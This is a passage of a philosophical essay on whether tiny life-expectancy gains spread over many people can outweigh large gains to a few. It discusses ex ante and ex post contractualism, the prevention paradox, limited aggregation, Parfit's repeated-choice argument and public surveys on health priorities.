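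The repair makes the answer depend on facts nobody has. If 25 of the million people already carry an undetected fatal illness that the second programme would cure, each of the 25 has a claim to 40 years. If who will fall ill is still a matter of chance, each of the million has a claim to an expected 8.8 hours. For many deaths, such as a heart attack thirty years from now, nobody knows how far the outcome is already determined.

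A problem with the ex post view is that it favours vaccine 1, which leaves a million children with a paralysed leg, even though each child had better prospects with vaccine 2. It may also rule out ordinary activities such as flying, since someone will almost certainly die in a crash eventually.

Steuwer adds a subtler problem. Imagine exposing 40 million Californians to a 1 in 40 million risk of death each, in one of three ways:

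- A giant wheel picks exactly one victim.
- A separate random device is aimed at each person, with a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies.
- A gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone.

The expected number of deaths is one in each case. A natural way to apply the ex post view is to take the claim of whoever ends up worst off and discount it by the chance that anyone is harmed. The discounted claim is a full death for the wheel, 63 percent of a death for the separate devices, and one 40-millionth of a death for the gas. An ex post contractualist must either treat the gas as trivial, although it has the same expected deaths as the wheel, or add up 40 million tiny claims. Anyone who adds them up needs a reason not to add up trivial annoyances as well.

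The same happens with the second programme. If a draw picks 25 winners, the strongest ex post claim is 40 years. If a single draw gives all million people together a 1 in 40,000 chance of gaining 40 years each, the strongest claim falls to 8.8 hours and the two programmes tie. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument also doesn't apply to the single draw, because everyone gets the same outcome.

Most people seem to care about both prospects and outcomes. *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health* (Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen, 2023) found that students tended to prefer giving two groups the same even chance of living 30 or 40 years to giving one group 40 years and the other 30. In a 1988 study by Keller and Sarin, most students preferred trying to rescue two groups of trapped miners, with an even chance of losing everyone, to saving one group chosen at random.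 By contrast, in a later survey about health in Spain, people disliked the risk of a large total loss more than they disliked inequality between the groups.

### Identified and statistical lives

If the 25 people in the second programme were already known by name and lying in hospital, the total would still be 1,000 life-years, but the public would probably find it much harder to give everyone 8.8 hours instead. Philosophers and economists distinguish identified lives, which are people known to be in danger, from statistical lives, which are the unknown people whom a small reduction in risk will save.

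Frick's example is a miner, Jones, who is trapped and will die unless the company pays for an expensive rescue. Spending the same money on mine safety would cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent, which should save two lives. On the ex ante view, the company should rescue Jones because his claim not to die is far stronger than any other miner's claim to a two-point reduction in risk.

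Rüger answers that this argument favours Jones because Jones's claim is stronger, and that it gives no reason to favour a person merely for being identified. An ex post contractualist need not abandon Jones either, because although two miners would be expected to die without the improvements, the chance that at least two would die is only about 60 percent. Frick's argument also has trouble with larger numbers. If 1,000 other miners were at risk, the improvements would save about 20 lives, and Frick accepts that the company should then let Jones die. Frick explains this by adding a separate principle about the total loss of life, but an ex post contractualist could use the same principle to avoid paralysing a million children.

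The question arose in practice over HIV funding. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that long-term funding should go to whatever saves more lives, even if that means favoring prevention over treatment for people who are already ill. They reasoned that all lives have equal worth, so nobody should get priority because they have been identified. Frick's *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* challenges that inference. Two lives can have equal worth even when one person has a much stronger claim to help, as Jones does. Brock and Wikler's premise is hard to deny, but their conclusion follows only if the number of lives saved is all that matters.

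### The prevention paradox

Most people who benefit from public health measures are statistical lives, meaning that no one can identify them individually. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished why one person falls ill from why a whole population has a high rate of illness. A high-risk strategy finds and protects the most vulnerable people, while a population strategy lowers everyone's risk a little.

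Suppose 1,000 people have a 10 percent risk of some disease and 99,000 have a 1 percent risk. The smaller group will have 100 cases and the larger one 990. Halving the risk in the smaller group prevents 50 cases, while cutting everyone's risk by a tenth prevents 109. Yet the wider measure lowers the risk of each person in the larger group by only 1 in 1,000, while the narrower one lowers the risk of each person in the smaller group by 1 in 20.

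Rose described a prevention paradox, in which a measure that does much for the population "offers little to each participating individual" (quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*). Dementia is a recent example. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a British population for 29 years and found that most cases arose among people at normal risk, and that most people at high risk never developed dementia.

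The paradox is not a contradiction. If each person's expected gain is larger than the burden on that person, the measure is in everyone's interest beforehand, however small the gain, as with wearing a seat belt. The difficulty comes when the burden on each person is also small but certain. Rose warned that a population strategy exposes everyone to side effects for a slight chance of benefit, as *Combating Disease Mongering* recalls, and that people may have little motivation to take part. A pill that adds 8.8 expected hours would not be worthwhile for anyone who spent ten hours of their life collecting and taking it, although the calculated total for a million users would still be 1,000 life-years.

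The high-risk strategy tends to attract more support because it concentrates on people who are likely to benefit, according to *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*. An ex ante contractualist also has a principled reason to favor it, since people at high risk have stronger claims, but an official who counts expected life-years will often choose the population strategy.

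### When nobody can tell who gains

For most real policies, death records cannot show whether many people gained a little or a few gained a lot. Even with a perfect survival curve, we could not tell whether everyone gained 8.8 hours or 35 to 40 people gained 25 to 30 years each and the rest gained nothing. A real study's curve would also be imprecise, because ages at death vary so widely that chance alone makes the average lifespan of a million people uncertain by about five days.

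Someone who decides by the strongest ex post claim needs to know how the gain is distributed, and such data don't show that. The strongest claim is 8.8 hours if everyone gains, but more than 25 years if a few dozen people get the whole gain. COMEAP's pollution estimate leaves a similar range, from three days each to 11½ years each, depending on how many people are affected. Steuwer's repaired ex ante view doesn't resolve the question either, unless someone can tell whose outcome was already determined.

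Other views can be applied with less information. The expected utility of longevity depends only on the chance of dying at each age, which can be read from the survival curve. Two policies that produce the same curve therefore offer the same prospect to anyone who doesn't know whether they will gain, whatever their attitude to risk. This means an analyst can use Frick's ex ante view to rank policies once they know how prospects differ between groups, such as the old and the young. An egalitarian who cares only about how long the worst-off people live can also rank policies by their survival curves, because policies with the same curve produce the same distribution of ages at death.

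Counting expected life-years requires the least information, only the area between the two survival curves. This makes the method practical but doesn't show that it is right, since any method that ignores who gains can be used when nobody knows who gains. Some philosophers have proposed replacing cost–benefit analysis with contractualism in public health emergencies, and Bognar argues against this in *Trading off lives and livelihoods*. For small changes in life expectancy, there is a practical case for agreeing with Bognar, at least about the ex post version, because an official choosing between cleaner air and safer roads cannot wait to learn who would gain when no study could show it.

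An official may not always need to know how a policy's gains in life expectancy are distributed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle is that if one option would be better whatever the missing facts turned out to be, we should choose it without them. By this principle, an official should adopt a clean-air rule if it would be worth its cost whether it gave every adult a few extra days of life or a small minority many extra years.

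## Whether tiny gains to many can outweigh a large gain to one

Suppose the new rule were certain to give each of 60 million people one more day of life, about 164,000 life-years in all, and the same money could instead give one person 40 more years. The rule would add about 4,000 times as many life-years, but some philosophers would still help the one person, no matter how many others each missed out on a day.

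A year has 525,600 minutes, so on a count of life-years, it is better to give 525,601 people one more minute each than to give one person another year. Hardly anyone would notice the extra minute, while a year is long enough to finish a book or see a grandchild born. To many people, one person's year seems more important than a minute each for any number of others.

### Claims too weak to count

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek argued that losses to different people do not add up to a larger loss, because nobody suffers the total. If fifty people each have a headache, nobody has a headache fifty times as bad. Taurek concluded that someone who could save either one stranger or five could fairly toss a coin.

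Few philosophers accept the coin toss, but many share Taurek's doubt when the losses are small. Dougherty (2013) retells T. M. Scanlon's best-known example in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*. A worker has fallen onto electric cables in a television studio and is in agony. Turning off the power would end the agony, but billions of viewers would miss the climax of the World Cup final. Scanlon thinks we should turn off the power, however many people are watching.

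But Tomlin points out in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) that if we never add claims together, we would have to save one person from death even if a billion others would be paralysed as a result. To avoid such conclusions, Scanlon took a middle position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, we may add up smaller harms if each is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one, and should otherwise prevent the larger harm whatever the numbers. Philosophers call this limited aggregation.

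Alex Voorhoeve gave the idea its most exact form in 2014, in five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when we cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

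If one person would gain a year and each of the others a minute, step 4 excludes the one-minute claims, so the year takes priority however many others there are. If the others would each gain three months, their claims probably still count. Five people gaining three months each would then outweigh one person gaining a year, provided all six were equally badly off.

Voorhoeve decides which claims are close enough by asking what people may do for themselves. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, restates the test as whether a person would have a duty to bear the smaller loss so that a stranger could avoid the larger one. We must put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so headaches do not count against deaths, but we need not give up our legs, so lost legs do count. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, explains why this seems fair. It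 would be wrong for a person with a headache to take the medicine and let someone else die, so that person cannot complain when a third person gives it to the dying patient.

By this test, a day of life does not count against a stranger's 40 years, since few people think it would be acceptable to keep the day and let the stranger die. The 60 million days therefore do not count against even one claim of that size. A day might still count against a week, so the theory does not treat a day as worthless.

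The test may not explain why people judge as they do. *Partial Aggregation*, by Kneer and Viehoff, reports three experiments with 383 people, whose judgements often fit limited aggregation. But where people drew the line between favouring themselves and helping others did not significantly correlate with which harms they would add up as bystanders. The test could still be a good justification for limited aggregation, though it has less support from common sense than Voorhoeve's argument suggests.

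Simpler ways of protecting the person with the most to lose give less protection. *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, by Luptakova and Voorhoeve, compares the death of a 20-year-old, who would otherwise live in good health to 80, with a mild ailment lasting the same 60 years. If the ailment takes away the equivalent of a thousandth of a healthy year annually, a thousand cases equal the death. A Norwegian committee has proposed counting each year lost to the gravest illnesses three times, which raises the number to 3,000. Tripling the weight of the year in the minute example likewise raises the number of people needed to about 1.6 million, so in a large enough country the minutes still outweigh the year.

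A cap on the total value of minor harms would stop them from ever outweighing a large one. Steuwer objects to such caps when they apply to every kind of harm, as they do in some theories. Near the cap, helping one more person adds almost nothing, so we might have to save a very large number of people from a severe disability and one more from a headache, even though we could have saved all of them and the extra person from the disability.

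### A year for each person in turn

Derek Parfit replies in *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003) by repeating the choice. He imagines a community of 1,000,001 people in which we choose, once for each member, whether to give that member another year of life or the other million people another minute each. If we always choose the year, everyone gains 525,600 minutes. Always choosing the minutes would give everyone a million, which is 474,400 minutes, or about 11 months, more.

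The table follows the series, again comparing each person with how they would have fared had we chosen the minutes every time.

| Choices made so far | People who have had their year | People still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 364 days ahead | 17 hours behind |
| 100,000 | 296 days ahead | 69 days behind |
| 525,601 | level | 1 year behind |
| 1,000,001 | 329 days behind | nobody left |

Just over halfway through the series, even the people who have already had their year have lost more time than they gained. We can tell that the series has gone wrong without comparing one person's gain with another's, because each person can weigh their own losses against their own gains. Everyone ends up worse off whenever the minutes in a single choice add up, across everyone, to more than a year, which is exactly when a count of life-years favours the minutes.

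The argument also works when the choice is between a day for each of many people and 40 years for one. In a community of 20,000 that chose the 40 years every time, once for each member, each person would gain 40 years and forgo 19,999 days, or nearly 55 years. The series could not be run with 60 million people, because nobody could live 164,000 years longer. But if a day for each of 20,000 people outweighs one person's 40 years, a day for each of 60 million surely does.

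### Does a bad series make each choice wrong?

The philosopher Richard Chappell argued online with a commenter named Doug, who agreed that choosing the year a million times would be wrong but denied that choosing it once must be. Doug argued that it would be wrong to give someone 50 doses of Tylenol in 50 minutes, yet one dose does no harm. Chappell replied that the effect of each dose depends on the doses before it, whereas a year is worth the same to Bob whether or not Jim has also had one. If the choices are independent and alike, and the whole series is wrong, then each choice in it is wrong.

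Doug accepted that the consequences were independent but thought the number of repetitions might still change which principles people could reasonably reject, and so change what is right. Chappell granted that a contractualist might adjust the theory in this way, but said the more interesting question was which outcome is better, and thought Parfit's argument close to decisive on that question.

Dougherty's argument about small risks gives a reason to side with Chappell. Someone who leaves home unsure whether the gas is on may think it fine to take the chance today but foolish to take it every day. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake, because whether to go back on Tuesday depends only on that day's risk and inconvenience. If the total convenience is not worth the total risk, the convenience on any one day is not worth that day's risk.

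Independence can fail, as in Dougherty's example of a lifeboat whose chance of sinking doubles with every child who boards. The chance is 1 in 100 million with one child, 1 in 50 million with two, and 1 in 25 million with three. If we may accept a risk below 1 in 30 million to spare the children a long and miserable journey, we may send two children but not three.

Parfit's series resembles either the gas or the lifeboat, depending on which theory we are testing. If only life-years matter, each minute is worth the same whatever has gone before, so the choices are independent. A supporter of limited aggregation can deny that they are independent, because people who forgo a minute a million times have lost something serious. Tomlin notes that Scanlon and the philosopher Larry Temkin have made a similar point about medicine, where a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant when weighed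 against a death even if no single ailment is. Tomlin therefore thinks it better to apply limited aggregation to a whole policy than to each decision in it.

In the table, after 1,000 choices, the others have each lost 17 hours so that 1,000 people could gain almost a year. Most of us would think we were obliged to give up 17 hours to give a stranger a year, so these losses do not count and the policy stands. After 100,000 choices, the others have each lost 69 days. Few people would think they were obliged to give up that much so that a stranger could gain ten months, so the losses now count. The 900,001 people with such losses outnumber the 100,000 who gained, so the policy should have been to give the minutes.

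Limited aggregation therefore survives Parfit's argument, but the answer to a single choice now depends on how many similar choices there will be. This is awkward because someone has to decide which choices are similar and over what period to count them. A rescuer who will never face the choice again may have only the single case to consider. Parfit's series is closer to the situation of a government, which decides on small gains for large populations every year.

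### When the same people always lose

Parfit's series is worse for everyone only because so many different people get the year. Suppose instead that only 1,000 of the 1,000,001 people have a rare disease and could use it. After 1,000 choices in their favour, the series ends at the first row of the table. Giving out the minutes instead would have added almost twice as much life in total, but the 1,000 people are each nearly a year better off, so they have no reason to regret the choices.

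The opposite policy, always choosing the minutes, would deny each of these 1,000 people a year of life and give them less than 17 hours. Parfit's argument doesn't justify this to them, because their turn to benefit never comes. Defending the policy to them requires the disputed claim that other people's gains outweigh their loss.

Real policies fall somewhere between these cases. Over a lifetime, most people will breathe dirty air and need expensive treatment, so they will gain from some decisions and lose from others. People born with a rare illness are usually the ones who need the large gain, and a long run of decisions in favour of small, widespread gains could leave them out every time. A government that relies on Parfit's reasoning should check whether the same people lose each time.

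### What a minute is worth

So far the argument has assumed that an extra minute is worth 1/525,600 of an extra year. Chappell's *Aggregating the Right Moments* (2017) questions this for the case most people picture, in which someone is on a deathbed. For that person, a further minute is worth very little, while a year would allow them to get up and do something. For a fair comparison, Chappell suggests imagining that the fatal illness starts a minute or a year later. The extra time then falls in the middle of an ordinary life, and for a few people the minute might be just enough to finish something that mattered. Chappell finds that the intuition against adding up minutes then disappears. Counting life-years misses this difference because it treats a healthy day and a day on a deathbed as equal in value.

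A reader of Chappell's essay objected that moving the minute into mid-life only lowers the threshold. Half a million pennies, or $5,000, are useful to one person, but a million people can do hardly anything with an extra penny each. Even if a minute is sometimes useful, it is hard to see how anybody could use an extra picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Below some amount, the reader wrote, adding up gains looks like "a sort of ethical homeopathy".

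Chappell answers that small amounts can push a few people past a point that matters. Suppose buses leave every half hour and people reach the stop at random times. Arriving a minute earlier makes no difference to 29 people in 30, but the thirtieth catches a bus they would have missed and saves half an hour. The average saving is still one minute per person. Chappell concedes that a thousandth of a cent is different. Bank balances do not normally contain fractions of a cent, so nobody is a thousandth of a cent short of the next whole cent.

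One objection to counting tiny gains is that time matters only for what people can do and experience in it, and a picosecond is too short to affect either. This seems right about picoseconds, but it is a weak objection to counting a day, which is long enough for a visit or a conversation. A minute is harder to judge, and a minute spent unconscious is probably worth nothing.

Chappell's reply also replaces tiny gains to everyone with moderate gains to a minority. Among a million people who reach the bus stop a minute earlier, about 33,000 save half an hour and the rest save nothing. The reply therefore supports adding up minutes, but it doesn't show that a truly tiny gain to each person has any value.

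### Objections to leaving claims out

Limited aggregation gives clear answers when there are two groups and everyone in a group has the same claim. Tomlin considers groups whose members have different claims. In these cases, a severe impairment is close enough to death to count against it, and a mild impairment is close enough to a severe one to count against that, but a mild impairment is too slight to count against death. Ten people with a mild impairment outweigh one with a severe impairment, and ten people with a severe impairment outweigh one who would die.

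A lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people who face mild impairment or ten who face severe impairment. The 100 have the greater total claim, so the crew sets off towards them. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the 100. If a claim counts only when it is serious enough compared with the strongest one present, the mild impairments no longer count. That leaves one death against ten severe impairments, and the ten have the greater total claim. Under this rule, the crew must turn around because they could also save a life where they were heading.

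Measuring each claim only against the claims on the other side avoids this result but leads to another. Suppose one group has a dying person and the other has ten people facing severe impairment, whose combined claims narrowly outweigh the dying person's. Now add one person with a mild impairment to the first group and a billion to the second. The one person's claim counts because the strongest claim against it is only a severe impairment, while the billion claims don't count because they compete with a death. The one added claim could therefore tip the decision towards the first group. Tomlin had accepted limited aggregation until finding these cases.

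Steuwer proposes balancing claims in stages, starting with the strongest, and giving people with strong claims a veto. They can rule out any kind of claim too slight to count against their own, if counting it would prevent their rescue. The dying person in the lifeboat case has no reason to veto the 100 mild claims, which are on that person's side, so the boat keeps its course. In the case with the billion, the mild claims count on both sides or on neither, and the ten people with severe impairments are saved either way.

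The veto also addresses a case that Joe Horton designed as an objection to views that balance claims in stages without a veto. In Steuwer's version of the case, ten moderate impairments balance one severe impairment, ten mild impairments balance one moderate impairment, and mild impairments do not count against severe ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Whom to help, without a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
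| At first | 1 severe | 1,000 mild | Group A |
| After adding the same claims to both | 1 severe, 11 moderate | 11 moderate, 1,000 mild | Group B |

In the second row, ten of Group B's moderate claims balance the severe one, and the eleventh balances one of Group A's moderate claims. That leaves Group A with ten moderate claims, which Group B's 1,000 mild claims easily outweigh. Adding the same claims to both sides has let mild impairments outweigh a severe one. With Steuwer's veto, the person facing severe impairment can exclude the mild claims, so Group A wins in both rows.

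Frances Kamm's sore throat example supports the veto. We can save either of two dying people, and if we save the second we will have enough medicine left to cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives. Without a veto it would, because the two claims to life balance each other, leaving only the sore throat. Kneer and Viehoff found that ordinary people's judgements about such tie-breakers were as robust as their judgements in the simpler cases.

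Steuwer cannot avoid another of Horton's objections. Suppose we would help one person with a severe impairment before 1,000 people with mild ones, and in a separate decision would help 210 people with mild impairments before 11 with moderate ones. If we combine the decisions, the severe case and the 210 mild cases are on one side, and the 11 moderate and 1,000 mild cases are on the other. The second side now wins, even though we favored the first side in each separate decision. The 11 outweigh the severe case without any help from the 1,000, so there is nothing to veto, and the 1,000 outweigh the 210.

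According to Steuwer, every form of limited aggregation has this result, and it is acceptable because joining the groups changes what we can say to the person with the severe impairment. We could not have justified not helping them for the sake of mild impairments, but we can justify it for the sake of 11 moderate ones. That is a fair answer for a single rescue, but it is harder for a government to accept, because whether two measures come up separately or in one package often depends on chance timing.

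John Halstead and others have objected that adding an option we don't take can change which of the other options we should choose. Suppose we should help 100 people with mild impairments rather than ten with severe ones. Then we learn that we could instead save one dying person. The mild claims no longer count, because they are too slight to weigh against a death, and the ten severe claims outweigh the death, so we should now help the ten. Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that the new option matters even though we don't take it, because it would be disrespectful to let someone die in order to help people with mild impairments, but not in order to help people with severe ones. Tomlin finds this reply convincing.

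Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, answers a similar objection with a game of Scrabble. Anne always beats Bill, Bill always beats Clara, and Clara always beats Anne. Someone who has to bet on a game among all three has no best choice and might reasonably pick Anne. If the organisers disqualify Bill, the bet should move to Clara, although nobody had bet on Bill. Removing an option can therefore change the best choice without any irrationality.

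*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) adds uncertainty with a case in which a ship carries medicine to three islands. Without it, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Under limited aggregation, lost arms can count against a death, and lost fingers against lost arms, but lost fingers cannot count against a death. The view therefore favours B over A, C over B, and A over C.

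The ship is in fog between two of the islands, and the captain does not know which. There are three equally likely positions:

- A is near and B is farther away.
- B is near and C is farther away.
- C is near and A is farther away.

Limited aggregation favours the farther island in every position, so the captain should apparently head there without waiting for the fog to lift. But each islander has a one in three chance of rescue whichever way the ship turns, and rescue from the farther island comes after a stressful delay, so every islander would prefer the captain to choose the nearer one. Someone who just adds up the harms avoids this conflict, because they would choose the nearer C over A.

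Kowalczyk shows that supporters of limited aggregation can avoid the puzzle by applying their view either to people's prospects, which favours the nearer island, or to what would happen in each position, which favours the farther one. This is the same choice as between the ex ante and ex post views, and each has the problems already described. These puzzles show that a theory excluding some claims must give up other principles that seemed safe, but they don't prove that tiny claims must count. How much that loss matters depends on how sure we are about the World Cup case.

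### Painkillers and health budgets

The economist and philosopher John Broome thinks public institutions already add up tiny gains. Over a few years, British hospitals give patients millions of painkillers for headaches, which together would eventually cost enough to save a life. Broome infers that the health service values curing all those headaches as much as saving a life, and he agrees with that valuation.

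Kelleher accepts that the hospitals are right to give out painkillers but disputes the explanation. Each patient could reasonably accept a very slightly higher chance of missing some life-saving treatment in return for reliable relief from headaches. The policy then trades gains and losses within each person's life, as people do when they drive to a shop for aspirin, rather than weighing one person's headache against another's death. Kelleher thinks the health service may give weight to such preferences only because it already spends heavily on saving lives, and that someone with a single chance to prevent a death should take it.

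The same reasoning can support the one-day rule. If each of the 60 million people were equally likely to be the one who gains 40 years, each person's expected gain would be about 21 seconds of life, compared with a certain gain of one day. Almost everyone would choose the day. The reasoning fails if people already know who the one person is, because that person would give up 40 years for a day.

Health budgets also differ from rescues because an official can divide the money. Tomlin imagines a hospital with $1 million, one dying patient who would be cheap to save, some patients with severe impairments that are very expensive to treat, and a great many with mild impairments that are cheap to treat. If the hospital compares every claim with the dying patient's, the mild impairments are too minor to count, so after saving that patient it spends the rest on a few severe cases. Tomlin finds this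 odd because the dying patient is now safe, and the mild cases would take priority if the hospital were choosing only between the other two groups.

The Netherlands has built a form of limited aggregation into its health insurance. Luptakova and Voorhoeve report that the country's health care institute accepts treatments costing up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, with higher limits for more serious conditions. If a condition deprives the patient of less than a tenth of a healthy year annually, or about five weeks, its treatment does not qualify for public money that could pay for life-saving care. Voorhoeve defends the principle but thinks the cut-off should often be much lower.

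### What people say when asked

Luptakova and Voorhoeve surveyed the British public about such choices. They recruited 446 people online and kept 389, excluding most of the others because they did not rank the three illnesses by severity as the survey intended. The illnesses were a fungal infection of the toenails, paralysis of the lower body and a fatal immune disorder. Respondents first chose between programmes that would each cure 100 people. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally good, or that no number would be enough.

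Seventy-one percent said that no number of toenail infections would be enough, but only 13 percent said so about paralysis. Respondents' pairs of answers fell into four groups:

| Pattern of answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Enough cases of paralysis can outweigh the deaths, but toenail infections never can (limited aggregation) | 33% |
| Enough cases of either can outweigh them (full aggregation) | 12% |
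| Nothing can outweigh them | 12% |
| None of these | 44% |

Most people in the last group gave equal priority to curing 100 people of illnesses they had rated as differently severe. The result is therefore stronger evidence against full aggregation than for limited aggregation. Twelve percent of respondents support full aggregation, the principle behind most cost-effectiveness analysis, but two thirds gave answers that do not fit limited aggregation. Under a broader definition of equal priority, which includes people who thought paralysis almost as bad as the fatal disorder, the share whose answers fit limited aggregation falls to 25 percent.

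Earlier surveys found the same contrast. In a large American study by Damschroder and colleagues, 40 percent of respondents said they would cure ten people of paralysis in all four limbs rather than any number of people, up to a million, of paralysis in one foot. Only 7 percent said this when the larger group had paralysed legs.

A Chinese survey of 500 adults is closer to the subject of life expectancy because it asked about years of life. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* (2025) compared programmes that each added 100 healthy life-years in total, divided among different numbers of 20-year-old patients. Respondents said how many people would have to gain ten years each to make a programme equally good. Someone who counts only life-years would always answer ten.

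| Gain per person | People who gain | Respondents who preferred to spread gains | Respondents who preferred to concentrate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 89% | 7% |
| 2 years | 50 | 63% | 24% |
| 5 years | 20 | 34% | 38% |
| 20 years | 5 | 4% | 78% |
| 50 years | 2 | 17% | 75% |

The researchers estimated that people would rather give a little to many when the gain is below 4.6 years, and a lot to a few when it is above that. This is almost the reverse of earlier findings in Europe, where people tended to concentrate gains when the gains were very small and to spread them once they passed a minimum. Estimates of that minimum ranged from six months in Denmark to 9.1 years in a small group of Spanish students.

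The 89 percent gives little support to the one-day rule, because the smallest gain in the Chinese survey was a year, and a day is far below every European estimate of the minimum. The survey's method may also have shaped the pattern. Respondents could not say that two programmes were equally good, and they tended to pick the higher numbers in the lists they were offered, which would exaggerate the preference both for spreading small gains and for concentrating large ones. When about half of them repeated the survey two weeks later, their answers about gains of 20 and 50 years were not very consistent.

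Wording can also change the answers. In Damschroder's study, 12 percent of American respondents gave equal priority to unequal illnesses when the question reminded them that the other group would go untreated, compared with 43 percent when it asked which group would benefit more. A respondent who says no number is enough may hold a considered view, or may be refusing to put a value on a life.

Surveys are still useful to governments that ration care on the public's behalf. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and placed tooth capping above surgery for appendicitis. The public was outraged, and the state withdrew the list. The officials could have anticipated this reaction by surveying people first, but a survey could not have established whether the public was right.

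Philosophers also use widely shared judgements as evidence, but these judgements are weaker evidence if people misjudge very large numbers or imagine that every extra minute would be spent on a deathbed. The British and Chinese surveys did not ask about repeated choices. Someone who would give one person an extra year rather than give any number of others an extra minute might still vote against a policy of making that choice a million times.
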